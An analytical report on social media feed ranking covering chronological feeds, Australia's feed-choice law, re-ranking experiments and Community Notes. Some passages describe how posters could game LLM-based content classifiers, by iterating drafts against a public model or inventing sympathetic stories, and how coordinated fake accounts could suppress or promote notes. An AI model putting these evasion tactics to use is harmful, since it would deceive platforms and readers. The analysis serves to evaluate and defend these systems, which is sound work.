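| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Posts in the ranked feed also had far more likes, averaging 13,212 against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Neither affective polarisation nor well-being changed, so the chronological feed was no healthier by the usual tests, though many people would call it healthier because it had more journalism and less activism. A shift towards conservative opinions is a good reason to care who controls the ranking, but it is not a change in how healthy people's interactions are.

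### How posters game a feed sorted by time

A chronological feed orders posts only by when they went up, so the obvious way to get more attention is to post more often. If a user follows 40 friends who each post every other day and four brands that each post five times a day, the feed gets 20 posts a day from friends and 20 from brands.

| | Posts from friends | Posts from brands | One doubling brand's share of feed | Friends' share of feed |
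|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 20 | 12.5% | 50% |
| One brand doubles its output | 20 | 25 | 22% | 44% |
| All four brands double | 20 | 40 | 17% | 33% |

The first brand to double its output nearly doubles its share of the feed. Once the others copy it, much of the gain disappears, but no brand can cut back without losing share, and users now see far fewer of their friends' posts. Because the posts don't have to be good, a poster with a fixed number of hours would do better to write ten thin posts than one careful one.

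In a chronological feed, a post published just before followers open the app will sit near the top. A poster can also delete yesterday's post and publish it again this morning, and an operator with several accounts can persuade people to follow all of them. Ranked feeds have some protection against these tricks. X, for example, lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, and a model that predicts engagement will usually learn that few people respond to a brand's ninth post of the day.

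The main defence in a chronological feed is the unfollow button. A poster who loses a follower loses all of that person's future views, so pure flooding is risky. Unfollowing works less well against an account that posts one useful thing a day along with nine tiresome ones. A platform could also limit how many posts from one account appear in a row, or fold them into a single entry, without predicting anything about the user.

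Rage bait loses its direct advantage in an unranked feed, but it keeps an indirect one if the feed includes reshares, because followers can pass a provocative post on to strangers. Removing reshares as well would close that route, but in the Facebook experiment doing so reduced users' news knowledge.

Constantin (2026) argues in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, and that removing the ranking would not remove the habit. The habit seems likely to last, at least for a while. But the ranked feed's rewards are only part of the explanation, since a feed sorted by time rewards volume even more directly.

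### Australia's feed-choice law

Australia has legislated to give social media users a choice of default feed, under the name "My Feed, My Way". The government published a draft on 8 September 2026 as part of a wider bill, the Digital Duty of Care. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Platforms must send new and existing users a notification offering a choice of default feed.
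- Users can opt in to a default feed that includes personalised recommendations.
- Alternatively, they can opt out of those recommendations and see the friends and creators they follow.
- The choice is for users over 16, and platforms must respect it when someone opens the app.

Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026 (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). No platform has to offer the choice yet. The bill lets the communications minister make rules on which services must comply and how their controls should work, and the government was still consulting on those rules after the vote (GeekRadar, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*, 2026). The wider duty of care has a 12-month transition, and the maximum penalty for breaching it is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever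 is greater.

The focus on the default is sensible, because a platform can offer a good "Following" tab and still return the user to recommendations on every visit. Three-quarters of the participants on X were using the ranked feed, which X had set as its default. The notification to new users may matter even more. If the ranking influences a chronological feed through the accounts people follow, someone who opts out on the first day will follow different accounts from someone who opts out after ten years.

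But the published terms don't specify the order of posts. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the plan as a switch to chronological feeds, which goes further than the government's announcement. A platform could apparently drop posts from recommended accounts and still rank posts from followed accounts by predicted comments. That would keep out strangers' rage bait but leave friends, publishers and political parties with the same incentive to provoke that Facebook gave them in 2018. The minister's rules could prevent this by specifying the order.

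### The European option without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, came earlier and uses a different test. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The requirement has applied to the first group of large platforms since August 2023.

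A feed without profiling need not be chronological. Meta chose to offer posts from followed accounts, newest first, but TikTok's main feed without profiling shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. That feed still ranks by engagement, using everybody's instead of the individual viewer's. This arguably makes bought likes more valuable, because one inflated total can raise a video's rank for every viewer.

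The European law also left room for a dispute about whether apps could return users to a profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. Facebook and Instagram did this when users closed and reopened the apps. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had to let Dutch users keep their choice. Australia's plan explicitly requires platforms to preserve it.

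### Does engagement fall by half?

Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, told an Australian press briefing on 10 September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when users switch off recommendations, and that satisfaction drops sharply. Constantin quotes him explaining that a chronological feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers".

There is good evidence that switching the ranking off reduces engagement. Time spent fell on both Facebook and Instagram when the ranking was switched off for some users in 2020, and on X, engagement rose among people who switched the ranking on. The size of the effect is less certain. Time spent on Instagram fell by about 11%, but the drop on X among people who switched the ranking off was too small to distinguish from chance.

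These results don't refute Mosseri. "As much as" describes the worst case, and he may have been counting likes and comments, which can fall faster than time spent. Instagram also relies much more on recommended videos than it did in 2020, so removing them now takes away more of the product. But he gave no sample, period or definition of engagement, so his 50% figure is weak evidence for deciding what the law should require.

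His point about publishers has some independent support. News organisations' share of posts on X was more than twice as high in the chronological feed. It is less clear whether users feel overwhelmed by that. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study used X slightly more often than the others.

Satisfaction deserves more attention than engagement. A fall in time spent may be what a user wanted when they opted out, and Constantin is right that it makes an odd warning. A fall in satisfaction would be a real drawback. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in satisfaction with life, but that measure is too broad to show whether people liked the feed. Mosseri's figures may also come from tests that imposed the chronological feed on users at random. People who ask for it would probably like it better than people who are switched to it without asking.

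Researchers could find out in Australia if platforms sent the notification to randomly chosen groups of users a few months apart. They could compare users who had been offered the choice with those still waiting, and ask both groups how they felt about the app. The rollout would also move enough people off the ranked feed at once for posters to notice. If a third of a newspaper's Australian followers left the ranked feed, its editors would have a reason to rethink what they post, and they would probably start by posting more often.

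## Experiments that re-rank feeds from outside the platform

A chronological feed removes the platform's ranking entirely, while a more selective change keeps the ranking and moves only certain posts, such as partisan attacks. For years, only the platforms could test such changes. Meta let academics run experiments in 2020, but only with changes it had approved, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Researchers have since found a way to run these tests without permission, because a feed on a website passes through the user's browser, where other software can rearrange it.

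### How the browser extension works

When someone opens X in a browser, the page asks X's server for a batch of posts, receives them as data and draws them on the screen. A browser extension, a small program that users add to their browser, can step in before the drawing. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how to build one and provide working code. A typical experiment goes like this:

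1. A participant installs the extension and gives it permission to read and change the platform's pages.
2. The extension catches each batch of posts as it arrives and sends the text to the researchers' server.
3. A classifier, meaning software that sorts or scores texts, rates each post. This is often a large language model with written instructions about what to look for.
4. The server reorders the posts by those ratings and sends them back for the browser to display.
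5. The extension records what the participant views and likes, and it can insert survey questions among the posts.

This takes a few seconds at most. The control group's posts are sent out and returned the same way, but in their original order, so a slower feed can't explain a difference between the groups.

The extension can re-rank only the posts the platform has already picked for that user. Moving some of them down is easy, but moving up a kind of post the platform rarely picks is harder, and researchers may have to add posts from elsewhere. The method also doesn't change feeds in phone apps.

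### Moving partisan hostility up and down on X

The best-known use of the method is an experiment that Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025). Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the design and early results in detail.

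The 1,256 people who finished the study were Democrats or Republicans who already saw some politics on X. A language model checked every political post in their feeds for eight features: hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with the other side, and biased readings of political facts. It flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the researchers changed the feeds.

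The study lasted ten days, with three days of the normal feed followed by seven days of treatment. It included two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed. In the second, with 529 people, it added flagged posts from other participants' feeds that matched the participant's own politics. For someone who saw 100 posts a day, the first experiment would reduce the number of flagged posts from about 11 to one, and the second would increase it from about 11 to 13. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had not removed anything, partly because of concerns about censorship.

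| Outcome (0–100 scales) | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Either result from the later survey would be weak evidence alone. The 95% confidence interval for the group with fewer flagged posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06, barely excluding zero. Together, the results are much more convincing because two separate experiments moved opinion in opposite directions. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. Most participants (74%) said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

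Surprisingly, adding about two flagged posts in a hundred had as large an effect as removing ten. Attacks from one's own side may cool feelings toward the other side more than the mixture X normally shows. But the match may be a coincidence, because the confidence intervals are so wide that the true effects could easily differ in size.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the shift to about three years of growth in American affective polarisation. They surveyed people the day after the treatment ended, and by then the effects on anger and sadness had disappeared.

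Reports differ on whether engagement fell. In the preprint, time on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly, though most changes were toward less engagement with a calmer feed (participants liked 4.2% of posts, against 5.0% in the control group). The Decoder reports that in the *Science* version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. A small loss of engagement therefore seems more likely than none.

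### Five rankings on three platforms

A one-week experiment on one platform can't show whether an effect lasts or occurs on other platforms. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, led by Jonathan Stray, tested five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. It began as a contest with $60,000 in prize money, judged by a panel of academics, which produced three of the rankings. Stray and colleagues chose the other two, with some funding from Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the classifiers those two rankings use.

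- *Uprank Bridging* reorders posts and comments by the average of six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests or outlook, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* uses the same average but subtracts points for insults, threats, stereotyping, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that the language model GPT-4o judged to be ideologically surprising. One of its model examples is a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It filters out outrage bait and conspiracy theories.
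- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about political or social issues with ones that a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, expects both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable. The model rates each post from 1 to 5 on behalf of each party, and a post needs at least 3 from both. No actual partisans vote.
- *Add News* leaves the existing posts in place and inserts others from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the user's interests. Half come from moderate outlets and a quarter each from left- and right-leaning ones, up to 15% of what the user sees.

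The table shows effects relative to the platforms' own rankings. "Experience" combines four survey questions about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on the platform, learned something useful, come across something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. "n.s." marks results not significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Experience (standard deviations) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
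|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (n.s.) | −0.025 (n.s.) | −0.30 (n.s.) | +0.15 (n.s.) | −0.19 (n.s.) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 (n.s.) | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (n.s.) | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 (n.s.) |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (n.s.) | −0.010 (n.s.) | +0.06 (n.s.) | −0.51 | +0.01 (n.s.) |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 (n.s.) | −0.04 (n.s.) |
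| All five pooled | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

The polarisation index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about being friends with supporters of each party. With the rankings pooled, the thermometer gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence and beliefs about the other side's support for it did not detectably change. News knowledge did not detectably change either, even with Add News, which was designed to inform people.

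Two rankings, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic and Add News, significantly reduced polarisation when tested separately, by very different means. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic has the better overall record because it also raised trust and did not significantly worsen people's experience. Add News had the worst effect on experience of the five rankings. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's announcement of the results, gives the lack of a user-testing cycle before launch as one possible reason. If so, a company could probably fix some of the problem with such testing.

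Promoting constructive posts without demoting toxic ones had no significant effect, but Stray and colleagues point out that this result is too close to the result with demotion to tell the two apart. They also mention the possibility that demotion makes the difference.

### How solid is the fall in polarisation?

The effect is small and partly uncertain. The change in the pooled index is statistically significant at the usual level, but the 1.5-point change on the thermometer is significant only at the 10% level. Treated participants felt slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, by about the same amount, and neither change was significant alone. So roughly half of the reduction may come from people liking their own party less, which counts as lower affective polarisation but isn't what most people would think of as reconciliation.

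It also affects the comparison with the experiment on X. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with Piccardi's 2.1 and suggest that the research may be producing replicable results. But Piccardi's figure covers only warmth toward the other party, and the matching part of Stray's figure is probably well under 1.5. Both experiments found effects in the same direction, which is some support for replication, but their comparable results are further apart than 1.5 and 2.1.

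Pooling the five rankings was reasonable because effects this small are hard to detect in groups of about 1,400, and all five estimates pointed the same way. The team also registered the pooling in advance. But the pooled estimate only shows whether a mixture of the five rankings reduces polarisation on average, and no platform would adopt such a mixture. The results for single rankings need more caution. Five rankings and eight survey outcomes give forty comparisons, and five of these were significant when about two would be expected to be by chance.

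Most people dropped out before the end of the study. More than 255,000 started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The team had planned for up to 12,000 final responses. People left the treated and control groups at about the same rate, so the comparison between them is probably fair. It is less certain that the results apply to everyone else, because the sample leaned Democratic (62%) and consisted of people willing to let researchers watch their feeds for months for about $10.

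These people also had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Their phones showed the normal feed throughout, and even on the computer the extension re-ranked only the first batch of posts on each visit (50 on X). This diluted the treatment considerably, so Stray and colleagues reasonably expect a larger effect from a ranking that also covered phones. The size of the increase is a guess, since nobody knows whether doubling exposure to re-ranked posts would double the effect.

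Some evidence also suggests that X mattered most. Among participants who had not used X before treatment, polarisation fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But this group, about half the sample, was too small to rule out an effect as large as everyone else's.

Such a small effect could still matter because it could last. Other methods of reducing partisan hostility, such as a video or a single conversation, change thermometer ratings by 5.4 points on average, but the gains tend to fade. A platform can keep a ranking running for years. By the final survey, participants had spent three to four months on the new rankings, long enough for any novelty to have worn off.

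### Would a healthier ranking cost the platforms money?

Stray and colleagues conclude that "economic tradeoffs do not preclude healthier algorithms", because the effects on engagement were small and sometimes positive. The minutes do look tiny, but participants spent few minutes on these sites to begin with:

| Platform | Average minutes a day on the computer | Pooled change in minutes | Change as a share |
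|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.6 | −0.37 | −7% |
| X | 3.0 | +0.32 | +11% |
| Reddit | 1.8 | −0.20 | −11% |

Any company would consider a 7% or 11% loss of time on its platform large. Total time across the three platforms fell by only about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level, but the smaller total loss doesn't help Facebook because it doesn't profit from time spent on X.

Another problem is that the pooled times are almost identical, to the third decimal place, to the results for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone. This is probably because the statistical model compares people whose treatment began on the same date, and the team assigned most of the control group the start date of those two rankings. The other three rankings started about a month later, so they had few controls to match and may have contributed almost nothing to the pooled figures. A simple average of the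 five separate results gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X (less than half the published gain) and −0.12 on Reddit.

Diverse Approval also cut time on X by 0.51 minutes, or about 17%, so healthier posts don't reliably keep people there longer. Piccardi's participants also seem to have spent less time on X when they saw less hostility.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation in the sample as a whole and raised time on X by about 16%. This is a good counterexample to the belief that healthier rankings always reduce engagement. The experiment suggests the opposite for Facebook and Reddit, where no ranking significantly increased time spent and several reduced it.

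The team doesn't know why X was different. Perhaps X's ranking was further from one that would have held people's attention longest. The formula it published in 2023 gave heavy weight to replies and, unlike the later one, did not include time spent on a post. Participants also liked, reposted and otherwise engaged more on X, so they were probably not just scrolling further to find something they wanted.

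Minutes are only a proxy for long-term revenue. A slightly worse experience might eventually drive people away, but a user who spends less time arguing might keep using the platform for longer. Six months of desktop data can't show which will happen. Managers may react to a drop in use as Facebook did when it weakened its demotion of posts that users called "bad for the world" after visits fell in a test.

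### Writing for a language model

None of the people whose posts appeared in these experiments knew that a classifier would score them, but they would find out if a platform adopted one of these rankings. Some of the resulting changes in how they post would be welcome, such as a politician deleting an insult to avoid a penalty, but others would be attempts to game the classifier.

The Challenge ran into a mild version of this problem, though posters didn't cause it. One of Jigsaw's classifiers was supposed to detect nuance, and in tests it scored a nuanced comment above one without nuance 88% of the time. On real feeds it mostly measured length, so the team dropped it. If they had kept it on a live platform, posters would soon have learned to make their posts longer. The classifiers for reasoning and curiosity had almost the same test result, 87%, and stayed in the ranking. They may well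 be sound, but the nuance classifier shows that a good test result is not enough to establish that.

The formula for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic gives a poster plenty to work with:

score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

Each term is an average of several scores between 0 and 1. "Manipulation" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and three related qualities. Suppose someone wants to attack a rival party's voters. A blunt post might call them idiots who neglect their children, while a polished one might use an invented story: "My neighbour votes for them. I sat with her little boy in hospital while she was at a rally. Poor kid." The scores below are made up, but the weights are real, and any quality not listed scores zero.

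| Quality | Weight | Blunt version | Polished version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal story | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Compassion | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Four other bridging qualities | 1/6 each | 0.2 each | 0.2 each |
| Stereotyping | −1/6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Toxicity | −1/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Insult | −1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Total score | | −0.13 | 0.31 |

The polished version would rank far above the blunt one, and it may do more damage because readers are more likely to believe it. A classifier that uses only the text cannot detect that the neighbour doesn't exist. Facebook's engagement-bait model had the same problem with posts about made-up first cakes.

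Posters could also hide hostility from the classifiers. In the Challenge, a photo or video with no text stayed where the platform had ranked it because the classifiers analyzed only text. Facebook's automatic image descriptions partly filled this gap, but an insult spoken in an uncaptioned video would have escaped the penalty. Piccardi's system flags posts with at least four of eight features, so a poster could avoid being flagged by including only three or by splitting an attack across two posts.

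A more serious weakness is that posters can test drafts before publishing them. Someone trying to rank well under Facebook's 2018 system had to publish a post and wait for real people to react. GPT-4o-mini is a publicly available commercial model, so a poster could ask it to rate a draft, reword the draft and ask again. Suppose each version of a post that should fail Diverse Approval has an independent 10% chance of passing by mistake. The probability that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real errors would be less independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but a page farm could automate hundreds of attempts for very little money. Stray and colleagues did not systematically validate this scorer even on ordinary posts, so its error rate before any gaming is unknown. A platform could slow this testing by using a private model, but posters could still learn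 from which of their posts spread.

Challenging Stereotypes would tempt people to make their views seem more surprising than they are, for instance by opening every attack on Democrats with "As a lifelong Democrat". Its main protection was that it drew replacement posts only from a list of 139 Facebook pages and groups, 413 X accounts and 95 Reddit communities. Add News similarly relied on chosen outlets. Such lists keep out anonymous page farms, but they also exclude honest newcomers and don't stop listed publishers from tailoring their posts to the ranking.

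A platform could measure much of this before launch by giving professional writers access to the classifier and paying them to rewrite hostile posts to score higher. Democrats and Republicans who hadn't seen the scores would then rate the original and rewritten versions. If the scores rose much more than the readers' ratings, the classifier would not be ready to rank a real feed.

Feeds that posters know about may come soon. Members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system for running such rankings on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X where users can choose feeds made by outsiders. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment already run there. According to Northwestern University (2026), more diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic posts without spoiling people's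 enjoyment, though they changed users' own behaviour only modestly. Bluesky's users lean left, so it is a poor place to study how the two parties would respond. But if many users chose such a feed, posters would have a reason to write for its classifier, and researchers could compare their posts from before and after.

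## Ranking by agreement across opposing groups

A platform can check whether Republicans and Democrats both value a post by looking at who has approved of it, whereas a language model can only predict whether they would. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) call this signal diverse approval, meaning approval from people who usually disagree with the poster or with one another. Ranking by diverse approval is the best-known form of bridging, which means favouring content that wins such approval or has qualities thought to ease division.

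Suppose one post has 100 likes, all from the left, and another has 30 from the left and 30 from the right. Ranking by total likes puts the first post ahead, 100 to 60. A simple bridging rule would count only the likes from whichever side liked the post less, so the first post scores 0 and the second scores 30. Under that rule, more likes from a poster's own side don't raise the score, so the poster has to get likes from opponents. People sometimes like an opponent's post because it is fair or well argued, even if they disagree with it.

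The platform also has to identify who usually disagrees with whom, which it can infer from past votes. Polis, a consultation tool used in Taiwan, sorts participants into clusters by how they vote on each other's statements and shows how much support each statement has in every cluster. Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish this approach from showing people more posts from the other side, which can make relations worse.

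The largest system of this kind, Community Notes on X, selects which user-written corrections appear under posts. It doesn't rank the posts themselves.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter started the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first a note needed 84% "helpful" ratings, which a group of like-minded raters could supply by voting together. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced this rule and is still the core of the system:

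predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system infers each rater's viewpoint from the record of who rated what, with no information about anyone's politics. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce those ratings, and raters who keep disagreeing end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) compared the results with political data from 13 countries and found that the model captures the main political divisions well.

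To appear on X, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters have a leniency of 0, and their viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Note A has 100 "helpful" ratings, all from the left. Note B has 30 "helpful" ratings from each side. Each "helpful" rating counts as 1, so the model has to account for the 0.8 above the mean.

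For note A, it can do this in several ways, because all the raters have the same viewpoint. The choice depends on a penalty for large numbers, which is 0.15 × helpfulness² + 0.03 × viewpoint²:

| Explanation of note A's ratings | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Predicted rating | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note is helpful | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0.096 |
| The note suits the left | 0 | −0.80 | 1 | 0.019 |
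| Mixture with the lowest penalty | 0.13 | −0.67 | 1 | 0.016 |

The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint, so the model attributes most of the support to viewpoint. Note A scores 0.13, far below the 0.40 threshold, and another hundred ratings from the left would barely change that.

Raters on the left and right all gave note B a 1, so viewpoint can't explain its ratings. If the note had a viewpoint of −0.80, the model would predict 1 for raters on the left but −0.6 for raters on the right. Any nonzero viewpoint would raise the prediction for one side and lower it by the same amount for the other, so the model sets the note's viewpoint to 0 and its helpfulness to 0.80.

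*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes help a note. If 100 raters on the right now mark note A "not helpful", its helpfulness rises from 0.13 to about 0.30. This happens because the model's prediction for each of their ratings was 0.2 + 0.13 − 0.67 = −0.34, and the rating they gave, 0, is higher.

A note's score also depends on how many ratings it has. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with support as strong and balanced as note B's would score 0.32 after six ratings, 0.40 after nine and 0.70 after sixty. The penalty makes it harder for luck or a small group to get a note published, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. Laprevotte reconstructed the model and found about 530,000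 unpublished notes that failed only on the helpfulness score. A third of these had good enough ratings but too few.

After the first calculation, the system drops raters whose ratings match the outcome less than two-thirds of the time and calculates the scores again. X has since added other checks, including one for groups that habitually rate together. In late 2025, it also added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

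### What notes do to a post's spread

In Twitter's own randomised tests in 2022, people who saw a post with a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it than people who saw it without one. The bridging model also seemed to choose better notes than the old supermajority voting rule. In a survey experiment, its notes made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes picked by the old rule. The survey covered only 38 notes, so the size of that gap is uncertain. In a later survey the effect was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

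More recent studies, as summarised by Laprevotte, found that notes cut reshares of misleading posts by 45–62%. These effects are large, but most notes arrive late. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an average delay of 26 hours for notes published up to January 2025. According to studies Laprevotte cites, about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened before its note appears. If a note then halves the remaining reshares, it prevents only about 10% of the total. According to Mehrotra (2026), in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*, X was working in July 2026 on a partial remedy that would notify people when a post they had liked, replied to or reposted later got a note.

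X published 8.3% of the notes written up to January 2025 and 10.7% of those written between November 2025 and August 2026. Some of the rest are bad or duplicate other notes. But a true note also goes unpublished if one side rejects it, which is most likely when the false claim is politically useful to that side. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed 1.9 million notes and concluded that the system, by design, does too little to moderate polarising content, including posts about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

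The 2026 midterm elections fit this pattern. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false election claims it checked. Cross-party agreement is thus a fairly cautious proxy for accuracy. Notes that pass are usually sound (in a study Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate), but the absence of a note is very weak evidence that a post is true.

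### AI writers and Meta's version

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI system, Community Writer, produces 52% of the notes that users rate helpful and X shows widely. It drafts notes in response to users' requests and posts, and human raters still decide which ones appear.

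That division of labour keeps the cross-group test but makes the programme less independent of X than its name suggests. DiResta (2026) notes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs all six of the dominant AI writers. X can now influence which corrections get written, and how, even if it can't publish one without raters' approval. AI writers can also draft a note within minutes, but this addresses only part of the delay, because people on both sides still have to read and rate it, and more drafts compete for the same raters.

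Meta began testing a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025, after announcing that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States. Truong and colleagues report that in its first few months 70,000 contributors wrote about 15,000 notes, of which Meta published about 6%, or roughly 900. Laprevotte describes the system as too slow and too open to manipulation to extend to more countries, citing a March 2026 opinion by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Meta says on its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, that the community decides what to write and rate. Outsiders can check how well the system works on X, which publishes its code and ratings, but not on Meta's platforms.

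### How few raters can change the result

Raters from one side can do little to get a note published, as note A showed. An attacker therefore needs accounts that appear to disagree with one another. The model estimates an account's viewpoint entirely from its past ratings, so an attacker can give an account a false viewpoint by rating old notes as a typical partisan would.

Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes for X, tested this in a simulation. They trained software to predict a note's viewpoint and helpfulness from its text, then had 100 fake accounts rate 100 existing notes each. The accounts were spread across most of the normal range of viewpoints. If such accounts all rate the same note "helpful", the model counts them as a diverse group in agreement. Up to 10.7% of notes with at least 10 ratings and a below-median score could cross the threshold with fewer than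 10 additional ratings.

This test used the core model without X's other defences, and the company has since deployed measures against the attack. Preparing ten accounts also takes about 1,000 ratings at the rate used in the simulation, but software can do most of that work, and the accounts can be reused on other notes.

Suppressing a note is much easier than promoting one. Laprevotte simulated attacks by established accounts on the core model:

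| Coordinated accounts | Published notes they could suppress | Pending notes they could promote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

A single rating can matter this much because many published notes barely pass. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, the median published note scores 0.416, and with a typical 57 ratings, one more negative rating lowers the score by roughly 0.01. An honest opponent's rating can therefore get a note unpublished as easily as a saboteur's. X's other checks may prevent some of these reversals, but an attacker only needs to hide a note for a few hours to cover much of the period when people are sharing the post.

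Truong and colleagues studied a broader campaign, in which some raters mark down every helpful note that leans a particular way. In their simulations, X stopped publishing nearly all the targeted notes once these raters made up 20% of the total, while other notes were unaffected. When raters were polarised and mostly rated notes from one side, a campaign by as few as 5% of them could be enough. The filter for unreliable raters failed because it judged everyone against outcomes that the saboteurs were numerous enough to shift.

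A campaign to protect one politician needs only enough accounts to outweigh the people who rate notes about that politician, which may be far fewer than 5% of X's raters, or more than 50,000 accounts. Even when all raters were honest, the simulated system usually missed more than 40% of the helpful notes if ratings were as sparse as on X, compared with only 1.3% when everyone rated every note. Too few ratings therefore cause both the missing notes and much of the vulnerability.

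Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) would give more weight to raters whose ratings track a note's quality. Laprevotte would publish a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes X has already published. Adding his rule to the existing system would publish 39% more notes. Because the rule lowers the bar for honest and dishonest notes alike, one established account could suppress 5.6% of published notes instead of 24.4%, but five could promote 17.7% of pending notes instead of 4.0%.

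Choosing raters at random would address the problem more directly, because contributors can currently pick the notes they rate. An attacker with ten prepared accounts would have little chance of getting several of them assigned to the same note. X already collects some ratings from randomly chosen users. Relying more on those ratings would probably slow publication, unless X asked many more people to rate each note.

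It is unclear how often real groups do any of this. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the publication's report on a pro-Conservative influence operation within the programme, so at least some people think it is worth trying.

### From notes to posts and comments

A feed could use the same idea to rank posts or comments. Facebook tested this on comments, according to leaked documents described by Nieman Lab. Comments that got favourable reactions from a varied audience tended to be better, and users were far less likely to report them for bullying, hatred or incitement to violence. Ovadya and Thorburn found that the same leak mentioned experiments using "diverse positive motifs", patterns of friendly interaction across groups, to identify good conversations about civic matters.

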